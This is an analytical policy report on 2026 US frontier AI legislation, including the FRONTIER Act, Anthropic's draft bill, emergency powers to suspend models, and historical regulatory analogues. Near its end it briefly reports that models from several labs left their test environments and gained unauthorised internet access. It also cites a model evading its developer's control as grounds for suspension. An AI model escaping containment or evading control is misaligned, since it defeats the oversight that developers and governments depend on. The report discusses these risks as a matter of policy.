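On 4 June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which covered subjects ranging from school lessons to liquid cooling. On 23 July they introduced a much shorter bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte's office describes this bill as part of the wider framework set out in the June draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

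People still confuse the June draft with the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that the draft would have displaced state law for three years, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace it with no expiry date. Yet in December the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year clause in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act".

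On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework, which is an outline rather than a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists its six areas. Anthropic had been offering lawmakers a separate proposal when Politico published it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

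| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Who oversees it | Emergency power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, report on each new model, licensed audits every six months | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | No section on emergency orders | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
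| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; duties rise with revenue and AI spending | Model reports, incident reports, framework, yearly audit, licensed assessments | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model before a court rules | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date |
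| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Continuous testing, audits before release, incident reports | NIST would write the standards | Not among its six areas | Not among its six areas |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier developers | Framework, model reports, incident reports, periodic outside evaluation | Commerce Department | A federal judge can suspend a model at the department's request | Displaces much the same state rules as the FRONTIER Act, and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

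### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much from SB 53, including its 10²⁶ threshold and its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check that they followed it. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending count as "very large" and must hire a licensed verification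 organisation to assess their precautions at least every six months, covering both the models they sell and the ones they use only internally.

Counting spending as well as revenue is better than counting revenue alone. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be a large developer under this bill but would fall well short of California's revenue test. But a laboratory with no product to sell would escape the upper tiers no matter how much it spent, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to fall within them.

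The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed assessment judges whether the framework is good enough. The adequacy of the framework matters more, and neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord sets a standard for judging it. The bill requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because nobody can measure a small chance of disaster precisely. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could also use the test to justify a substantial risk.

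The verification organisation would have some reason to be strict. It could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

The bill also requires the under secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years, but only allows the official to raise them. Raising them would keep ordinary models out of the system, as officials tried to do with the computer export limits. But the same provision mentions more efficient algorithms, which could let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another law to cover any that fell below the thresholds.

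### Pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, argue that one set of rules would be cheaper to follow than fifty. Schruers said inconsistent rules are hardest on small companies, although the frontier laws mostly apply to very large ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. He told Roll Call that this would stop states from dealing with new harms.

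The June draft made this easier to accept because its disclosure and audit duties would expire after three years, along with its limits on the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress would then have had to reconsider both. Fiefia's reply that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, which sets no end date.

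However, the FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws than the draft, which covered any state law specifically regulating how developers build models, including a California rule about disclosing training data. The act would displace only state rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting that relate to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, apply their general laws and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue under the federal act if they signed up to receive its reports.

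Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. The very large ones would have at least a year to hire a verification organisation, counted from when the first such organisation was licensed and ready for work. The clause on state law has no such delay. It forbids "new" obligations, which might spare laws already in force, but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. California's duty to publish a framework could therefore lapse as much as a year before the federal duty began.

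The administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reported that the order drew threats of legal action and objections from the attorneys general of 22 states.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

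An official who can stop a dangerous model could use the same power to punish a company the president dislikes. The unexplained suspension of Fable 5 made this a practical concern.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after the November elections that no member of the executive branch acting alone should be able to shut down a model. It wants Congress to name one responsible agency, set as objective a threshold as possible, and make the government prove its case to a judge before a shutdown. It points out that governments usually need a court's permission to search property or restrain speech, even when national security is at stake, and that courts have faster procedures for urgent cases. Cato accepts that protecting speech would slow the response to a real emergency.

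Anthropic's draft largely follows this approach. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent, exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Critics think the draft makes the government's job too hard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the judge would give no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, observes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the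 Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. But according to CNA, Bullock also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the wording on state law.

The objection about harm is the strongest, but one more sentence requiring the judge to weigh both sides would easily meet it. The objection about deference is less convincing, because a judge who simply accepted the department's assessment would offer little protection against a department acting in bad faith.

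Applying the objective threshold also takes judgment. Officials can count deaths after a disaster, but when deciding whether to stop a model, they have to estimate the chance of deaths that have not happened. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not say how probable that is. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years without causing harm, so the word "imminent" may restrain officials less than its supporters expect. A published testing method would help more than the threshold's figures do, because outsiders could repeat the test.

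The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first and puts most of the checks afterwards:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Congress must get a copy within three days.
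3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, where the secretary must show the evidence and justify the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

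No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary had issued a final one. The government suspended Fable 5 for 18 days, so an order of that length could end before a judge reviewed the evidence. But Anthropic would have received the reasons for the order, the conditions for lifting it and access to the information behind it. The department would also have had to argue that a jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

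The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would seriously limit executive power, but an administration might avoid the limit by giving a different reason for its order. Officials could claim that an order like the Fable letter concerned exports rather than catastrophe, and the developer would have to persuade a court that this was a pretext.

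The bill also leaves the decision to political officials. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice, and the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to act. As a compromise, an order could take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. This would keep most of the FRONTIER Act's speed and much of the protection Cato wants, although the court would need its own technical advisers to judge the evidence so quickly.

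Cato also suggests making companies liable for what their AI agents do. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, but this rule does not cover AI agents. Extending it to them would give companies a reason to contain their agents without giving officials a new power over models. Liability would work best for harms like a break-in at another company, and would do less about a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

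### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

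These majorities are too small to pass a contested law alone. Opponents in the Senate can usually delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Trahan is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If he withdraws, the bill may become stronger but lose one of the Republicans best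 placed to defend it to his party and the president.

Other proposals go much further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use after certain disasters. Trump has promised not to stifle the industry, and the pause has almost no chance of surviving a veto. Some Republicans might support Lieu's bill, but it raises the same question about political misuse, with the power given to a different department.

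A narrow law looks easier to pass. Companies have already promised outside audits under the White House Accord, and the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports. Congress could require either without giving anyone power over releases. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had yet to agree on a law's main provisions or on pre-emption. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful and told AP that the next Congress had "real dealmaking potential".

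The veto may also protect the president's freedom to act. Cato expects and welcomes its effect of keeping the new Congress to modest rules, but Trump could equally veto the limits on executive power that Cato wants. After the Fable episode, his administration may object less to an emergency power than to a clause barring the use of any other power.

Congress may tighten limits on chip exports to China before it legislates on AI safety. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding tighter limits to the annual defence bill. On safety, the states are likely to act before Congress. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Each new state law gives developers another reason to want a federal standard and Democrats more to lose by accepting a weak one.

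## What the cases have in common and where they differ

California's law on frontier AI is the newest of eleven early frameworks that governments set up between 1942 and 2025. Each of the other ten lasted one to thirteen years before it lapsed or officials or legislators made a major change to it.

| First rules | Who decided | What was compulsory | Who outside could see in | Main omission | First major change and its cause | Years |
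|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | A committee also responsible for building the bomb | Secrecy | A few legislators, who knew little | Protection for neighbours and patients | 1946 act: the war ended and scientists campaigned | 4 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | AEC; the president for weapons | State ownership of fissile material; secrecy | Joint Committee | Safety duties towards neighbours | 1954 act: rivalry over nuclear power | 8 |
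| American civilian reactors, 1954 | AEC, also the promoter | Licences | Joint Committee, courts | An independent regulator | 1957 law on hearings and published advice: the Michigan dispute | 3 (20 until the AEC's abolition) |
| British reactors, 1946 | Minister of Supply, later the Authority | Licences, but not for the state's own reactors | MPs, through questions | Outside inspection | 1959 act: the Windscale fire and the civil power programme | 13 |
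| Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | NSA | Nothing | Universities and journals | Authors who stayed away | Lapsed as the field grew | About 10 |
| Encryption exports, 40-bit limit, 1992 | State Department and NSA | Export licences | Courts, independent researchers | Security of ordinary users | Looser limits at the end of 1996: commercial pressure | 4 |
| Computer exports, limit in force in 1993 | The president | Licences above a stated speed | GAO, manufacturers | Clusters of small machines | Higher limit in 1994: faster machines | 1 |
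| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | NIH, also the funder | Precautions for grant holders | Scientific advisers, some local residents | Private companies | Looser rules in 1979: reassuring tests | 2.5 |
| Pathogen transfers, 1996 | CDC | Registration of senders and receivers | Nobody had a full list of holders | Possession without transfer | 2002 act: the anthrax letters | 6 |
| Federal AI order, 2023 | The president and the Commerce Department | Reports on the largest models | Nobody; officials kept the reports private | Power to stop a release | Revoked in 2025: a new president | 1.2 |
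| California's AI law, 2025 | Developers, with the attorney general enforcing | Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports | The public, through those documents | A limit on acceptable risk | None yet | – |

The dates involve some judgement. Congress changed how the AEC licensed reactors after three years but let it keep promoting them for twenty. The median framework lasted four or five years, depending on which change one treats as the end of the AEC's framework.

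### Secrecy and possession before safety

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act punished disclosure harshly and made fissile material state property, but dealt with safety only in scattered clauses. In biology, safety rules came first. NIH issued them for recombinant DNA in 1976, and Congress did not regulate the possession of dangerous pathogens until after the 2001 anthrax letters. The biologists had no military rival in mind, so this order fits the idea that security pressure leads governments to put secrecy and possession first.

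Governments may have regulated possession before safety partly because physical things are easier to control. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that governments find physical things far easier to control than information. An inspector can check who has uranium long before anyone knows how much exposure is safe, so governments would regulate possession first even without a rival. This can't explain why Congress punished disclosure so harshly, since secrets are harder to control than uranium.

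Rivalry doesn't always have this effect either. In 2023, a single order from Biden required AI developers to report both their safety tests and how they protected their model weights.

### The promoter as regulator

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the AEC and Britain's Minister of Supply all regulated programmes they were also trying to advance. Both American and British officials later defended such arrangements by arguing that hardly anyone outside the programme understood the technology.

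Congress made the AEC responsible for promoting atomic energy from the start, so its lack of independence did not develop gradually, as it does in Bernstein's life-cycle theory of regulators. In that theory, which *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* summarises, an agency set up after a disaster is zealous at first, then drifts towards the industry until another disaster revives its zeal.

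The same article treats capture, meaning an industry's hold over its regulator, as a matter of degree. It finds that the American regulator was captured on cancer testing for medicines, but less so than the European one. Dual mandates also vary. NIH both funded and regulated DNA research, but relaxed its rules only after experiments had tested the danger.

California is the strongest exception, since its attorney general neither builds nor funds frontier models. But the state still has an interest in the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before the law, recommended an approach that would protect consumers and also expand the market reach of California's leading companies.

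### Expert advice and the timetable

The AEC approved the Michigan breeder despite its advisers' doubts, which is the best evidence that officials set aside non-binding advice when it conflicts with a schedule. But Cockcroft got filters installed at Windscale despite a similar rush. He was a senior figure in the British programme, whereas the Michigan advisers could only write a letter, so rank may matter as much as formal power. Who takes up the advice may matter just as much. The armed services had not adopted Fred Iklé's idea of locks on nuclear weapons, but Kennedy did after hearing from the Joint Committee.

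Experts were probably overruled less often than the records suggest, because an overruled adviser may complain to Congress or leave an angry memorandum, while one who persuades an engineer to change a drawing may leave no record.

### Revision after a disaster

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. Outside the security field, for example, American drug makers did not need approval to sell a medicine until a 1937 disaster with the drug sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

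Only two of these ten revisions, however, followed an accident or attack: the British act after Windscale and the American one after the anthrax letters. The 1957 reactor law came after a commissioner told Congress about the advisers' doubts. The other seven had different causes, including commercial pressure, new evidence, the end of a war and an election.

Many accidents also changed little. Fallout from Trinity did not lead to a law protecting people living nearby, and the Soviet government hid the explosion at Mayak. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, a study of 85 countries over eight years, similarly found that more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk, after allowing for income, the type of hazard and how good the policies were to begin with. Countries can also respond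 differently to the same accident. *Radioactive reversal* (2017) notes that Germany turned against nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, while China, Russia and France did not.

What makes the difference? Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists several influences:

- whether the government already had a stalled reform it wanted to pass
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims
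- whether people thought it could happen to them
- how persuasively someone explained the crisis
- whether similar crises had happened before

In both cases where a disaster led to revised rules, a reform had already stalled. British officials had proposed a nuclear inspectorate before the fire, and Congress had said in 1996 that possession of dangerous pathogens should be regulated. But a list this long can explain almost any outcome afterwards, so it is more useful for studying a past reform than for predicting the next one.

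A disaster can even delay reform. Galanis (2026), writing about climate policy, distinguishes a disaster's effect on public beliefs from its effect on what governments do. A flood may make voters want action on climate change but use up the money and attention needed for it.

Some industries ask for rules before a catastrophe. Aviation leaders supported the American Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* records that the government still raised those standards considerably after later accidents, such as a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon.

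Governments rarely stop at the first law they pass after a disaster, and Balleisen estimates that the whole process often takes a decade or more. Suitability checks on people handling the most dangerous pathogens came twelve years after the anthrax letters, and Britain took forty years after the Windscale fire to license its weapons plants.

### Thresholds that age

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys is the clearest case of an outdated threshold, because officials kept it unchanged for more than four years while computers got faster. Presidents raised the limit on the speed of exported computers often enough to keep up with the market, but the limit could then no longer be used to identify dangerous machines.

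The strongest exception is the AEC's limit on plutonium in workers' bodies, which lasted at least 45 years. Computers changed far more than the human body in that time, so a threshold probably lasts longer if it measures exposure to a harm than if it measures what a machine can do. The 10²⁶ threshold for AI measures the computing used to build a model, so it is closer to the computer limit.

### Material, ownership and access

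A nuclear bomb needs a scarce material, which helped governments control who could build one. In the 1960s Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Treaties and alliances also helped limit the spread, but they too are easier to enforce when a weapon needs a large plant. Registers and export licences worked less well for bacteria, which multiply, and software, which can be copied.

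The scarcity of nuclear material did not protect people living near Hanford or Windscale, because the state that guarded the material was also the source of the danger. State ownership let a government close a plant with one order, but it also let ministers exempt their own reactors from inspection. Private developers were harder to direct, but disputes involving them more often reached a court. Officials then had to give reasons in public, as they did over Bernstein's encryption program and the Michigan reactor. This made the private cases easier to debate, though they were not clearly safer.

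Access worked best when the overseers also wanted to look, as the Joint Committee did with the bombs in Europe but less often with the AEC's plants. One remedy is an investigator whose only job is to find out what went wrong. Balleisen suggests a permanent, independent agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. It would need legal powers, its own money and a duty to check whether anyone followed its recommendations. After Windscale, Macmillan said that all the real experts worked under the Authority. A permanent agency would have had to train some experts of its own before the fire, which is expensive, but an inquiry appointed afterwards has no time to train any.

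### Built-in dates for revision

Only two of these frameworks had a meaningful date for revision. Congress simply extended the first AEC commissioners' terms as they neared expiry. The government loosened its rules on 56-bit encryption exports as the two-year permission of 1996 ran out, but commercial pressure was probably a bigger reason than the deadline.

The theoretical case for expiry dates is strong. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that they suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little at first and people tend to overestimate a newly vivid danger. By the time the law comes up for renewal, legislators can use what they have learned and the fear may have subsided. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which would force a regular debate and give opponents a chance to raise the alarm. Passing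 a law repeatedly takes effort, but Gersen points out that opponents have less reason to fight for early repeal if the law will soon lapse.

Many renewals have been perfunctory. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes a 2003 House of Lords debate on whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed keeping it. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that the House of Commons renewed a later set of terrorism powers in 2016 without debate.

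An expiry date may even make a bad law easier to pass. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) reports that Australia's domestic intelligence agency won support from both main parties for controversial new powers only because the powers would lapse after three years. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013) argues that American legislators accept excessive security laws because the laws will expire, then fail to correct them. They wrongly assume that the crisis will have passed by then, and they underestimate the president's influence over security policy. Kysar (2011) also disputes Gersen's claim that temporary laws tend to give legislators better information.

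Gersen himself warned that legislators might examine a temporary law less carefully. The British debates suggest he was right to worry, but they don't show that a proper review would fail. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, conclude that expiry dates can restore accountability only if the review is of high quality and based on evidence. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis expire after five or six years, and that independent experts judge them against criteria Congress wrote into them at the start (The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis*, 2018). Experts reviewing a secret programme would also need clearance to see enough of it to judge.

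The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens if the law lapses. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would then apply. Citizens regain some freedom when a secrecy power expires, but when a safety duty expires, companies may have no duty at all, and their allies in the legislature can demand concessions for renewing it. Minimal frameworks usually contain both kinds of rule, so a single expiry date for the whole law could weaken the part that protects the public.

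### Did thin rules cause the failures, or did haste?

A government in a hurry may write few rules and also build carelessly. If haste caused both, more complete rules might have prevented very little harm. Hanford offers some evidence for this. It had no legal limit on its iodine emissions, but it cut them sharply after the war, once its managers could wait longer for the fuel to cool.

Haste created many of the faults, but thin oversight probably made them last longer, because nobody independent had the job of finding them. Some persisted after the emergency had passed. Windscale's operators still lacked a detailed manual and enough thermometers five years after their first unexpected release of Wigner energy. The AEC kept the plutonium injections secret after the war, mainly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

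Haste can also produce detailed rules that fit badly. Romano argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, with little information and ready-made solutions, and then finds them very hard to revise. The 2002 pathogen law has some of these features, including an inventory requirement that suits uranium better than bacteria. The CDC's 2014 anthrax accident happened under that law's rules. The 1976 DNA guidelines were much shorter and written with less urgency, but they worked better.

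Separating the two causes properly would require a rushed weapons programme with strong independent oversight. The closest example is the Joint Committee's inspection of American bombs in Europe, which led to an order for locks within about eighteen months, at the height of the Cold War. This is only one success, and engineers could solve the problem with a switch, but it suggests that urgency does not make oversight impossible.

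### What so few cases can show

Some of the eleven frameworks are alike because officials copied from one another. Congress carried the definition of Restricted Data from the 1946 Atomic Energy Act into the 1954 one. Inman wanted a similar law for cryptography. California took its computing threshold from Biden's executive order. Similarities that come from copying are not independent evidence that security pressure leads to such rules.

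Studies of disasters have a related weakness. For *Recalibrating risk* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues chose cases in which regulation usually did change, so that they could examine how. They note that some crises, possibly including Hurricane Katrina and mass shootings in the United States, did not lead to significant reform, and that Congress adopted a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis. Even when a law does follow a disaster, the sequence alone does not show what caused the law. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* attributes the greater impact of crisis-driven financial laws partly to the Congresses that passed them, which tended to have more liberal members.

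Concealment that looks like a product of military secrecy also occurs without it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses how the tobacco industry suppressed independent research and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. The AEC may therefore have concealed unfavourable accident estimates as much to protect a product as because of the Cold War.

Harms that a rule prevented are harder still to count. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year without a rule, and a good rule halves it. The chance of going twenty years without a disaster would be 36 per cent without the rule and 60 per cent with it. Twenty years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the rule worked, because that outcome is about 1.7 times as likely with a working rule as without one. A single disaster in that period would be weak evidence against the rule,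 though it would probably influence the next law far more than twenty years without one.

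## What the cases are said to teach about AI, and the objections

Writers who look to history for advice on AI turn most often to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She sorts them by the problem they address: the first attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. The earlier works mostly cover the 1940s, while more recent ones cover later treaties, inspections and reactor rules.

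Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the two differ. Cold War strategists left terms for describing rivalry, and failed policies can serve as warnings. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed something equally bold, handing the world's uranium mines to an international body. Many of the works also explain why an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, would struggle with software. Hatz counts this as a lesson too, since it shows governments what not to copy.

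An analogy can hardly fail this test if both its similarities and its differences count in its favour. Hatz also left out works that did not study a nuclear case closely or make recommendations, which probably excluded some of the analogy's critics. Her review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of whether that history is a good guide.

Vermeer suggests that different kinds of AI need different regulatory approaches. A system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. Governments could treat low-risk AI much as they treated the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he points to genetic engineering as a precedent and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption. A single frontier model can move between these groups. Training it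 takes an enormous computing cluster, but if its developer publishes the weights, many people can run it. The nuclear approach therefore fits best before release.

### A licensing agency from the start

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). The main attraction of licensing is that it shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough before getting a license. Otherwise, officials must show that the model is dangerous, often after its release.

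*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American agencies that could serve as examples for AI regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from early research through clinical trials and keeps monitoring it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors in two steps and requires them to have equipment that prevents accidents. Comparable safeguards for AI might isolate a model from outside networks and stop its weights from leaking. A regulator could require approval before a company trains a model, offers access to it, or publishes its weights.

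Approval before a model's weights are published matters more than approval of an aircraft, because regulators can ground an aircraft later but cannot recall published weights. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model in ways that nobody tested, whereas an aircraft stays as approved unless somebody rebuilds it.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the heads of AI companies are less accountable to the public than an American president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. A president can order a launch alone, and polls show that most Americans are uneasy about this. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors, though their decisions could also eventually harm millions of people.

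Some supporters of central regulation are chiefly concerned with American leadership. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that the 1954 Atomic Energy Act helped the United States lead safely in nuclear technology because it opened the field to private companies under one clear federal regulator. The AEC is an awkward example, because Congress abolished it partly over its loss of public trust. Companies in the 1950s benefited from a regulator that was also responsible for promoting their industry. Their experience may support having a single agency, but it is a poor argument for giving that agency the AEC's dual mandate.

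Opponents reply that an agency concerned only with safety would halt progress, because its officials would be blamed for an accident they allowed, but hardly anyone would blame them for a medicine that arrived three years late because they held up the AI model that designed it. American nuclear power is weaker evidence for this claim than it seems. Licensing can slow an industry, but utilities built well over a hundred reactors under compulsory licensing and stopped ordering more mainly for economic reasons.

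Delay would matter more for AI than for reactors. A reactor may run for decades, so even a long review takes up a small part of its life. An AI model held back for eighteen months, the NRC's new limit for reactors, would be out of date. Mark and Scher consider approval rules sound in principle but worry that ordinary agency procedure is too slow. They also expect courts to insist that Congress pass a new law authorising an agency to apply such rules. An AI regulator would need firm deadlines, the power to change its tests quickly and a short list of models to examine.

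An AI regulator would also have to decide how safe is safe enough. According to Hatz, some researchers want developers to prove that particular risks stay below levels a regulator sets in advance. The AEC licensed reactors without a reliable estimate of the chance of the worst accident. An AI regulator would probably face similar uncertainty, so at first it might do better to judge a developer's precautions than to rely on a single number.

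### Disclosure first, stricter rules later

A gentler approach is to make companies publish their safety practices and report what goes wrong, then write stricter rules once evidence shows which are needed. California's law works roughly this way. The recombinant DNA guidelines are the best precedent, because NIH revised them as experiments showed which fears were exaggerated. Detailed rules written early can address the wrong problem or go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did.

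Klyman and Piliero prefer setting norms of behaviour to locking down AI development. One of their precedents is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted how close together warships could operate and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. It did not limit the ships themselves, so it did not become obsolete as navies acquired new ones. An AI version might require countries to give notice of serious incidents or large training runs. They also want governments to consider making companies assess the risks of advanced commercial models in secure facilities before release, as some biologists must do for dangerous experiments.

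Critics think light rules stay in place until a disaster. Gibbons writes that "corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option". Mark and Scher point out that Congress passed its main response to the 2008 financial crisis only after unemployment had peaked at 10 per cent. They fear that people might have no chance to recover and adapt after losing control of an AI system more capable than humans.

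Defenders of gradual rules can point out that only two of the ten older frameworks changed because of an accident or attack. But half of the changes relaxed or ended the rules, which weakens this argument. Three mainly gave the public more protection: the 1957 law on reactor hearings, Britain's 1959 act and the 2002 pathogen law. Two of those three followed a disaster. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give little reason to expect light rules to become stricter without a shock.

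Incentives may explain why. Unlike the biologists who wanted looser DNA rules, an AI company that wants to avoid stricter rules has little reason to look for evidence that would change the rules. Such evidence may also fail to persuade anyone. Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay from September 2026 discusses reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay predicts that these incidents will not create lasting political pressure by themselves, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. Officials did react, since the White House Accord followed within weeks, but Congress has still not passed a law.

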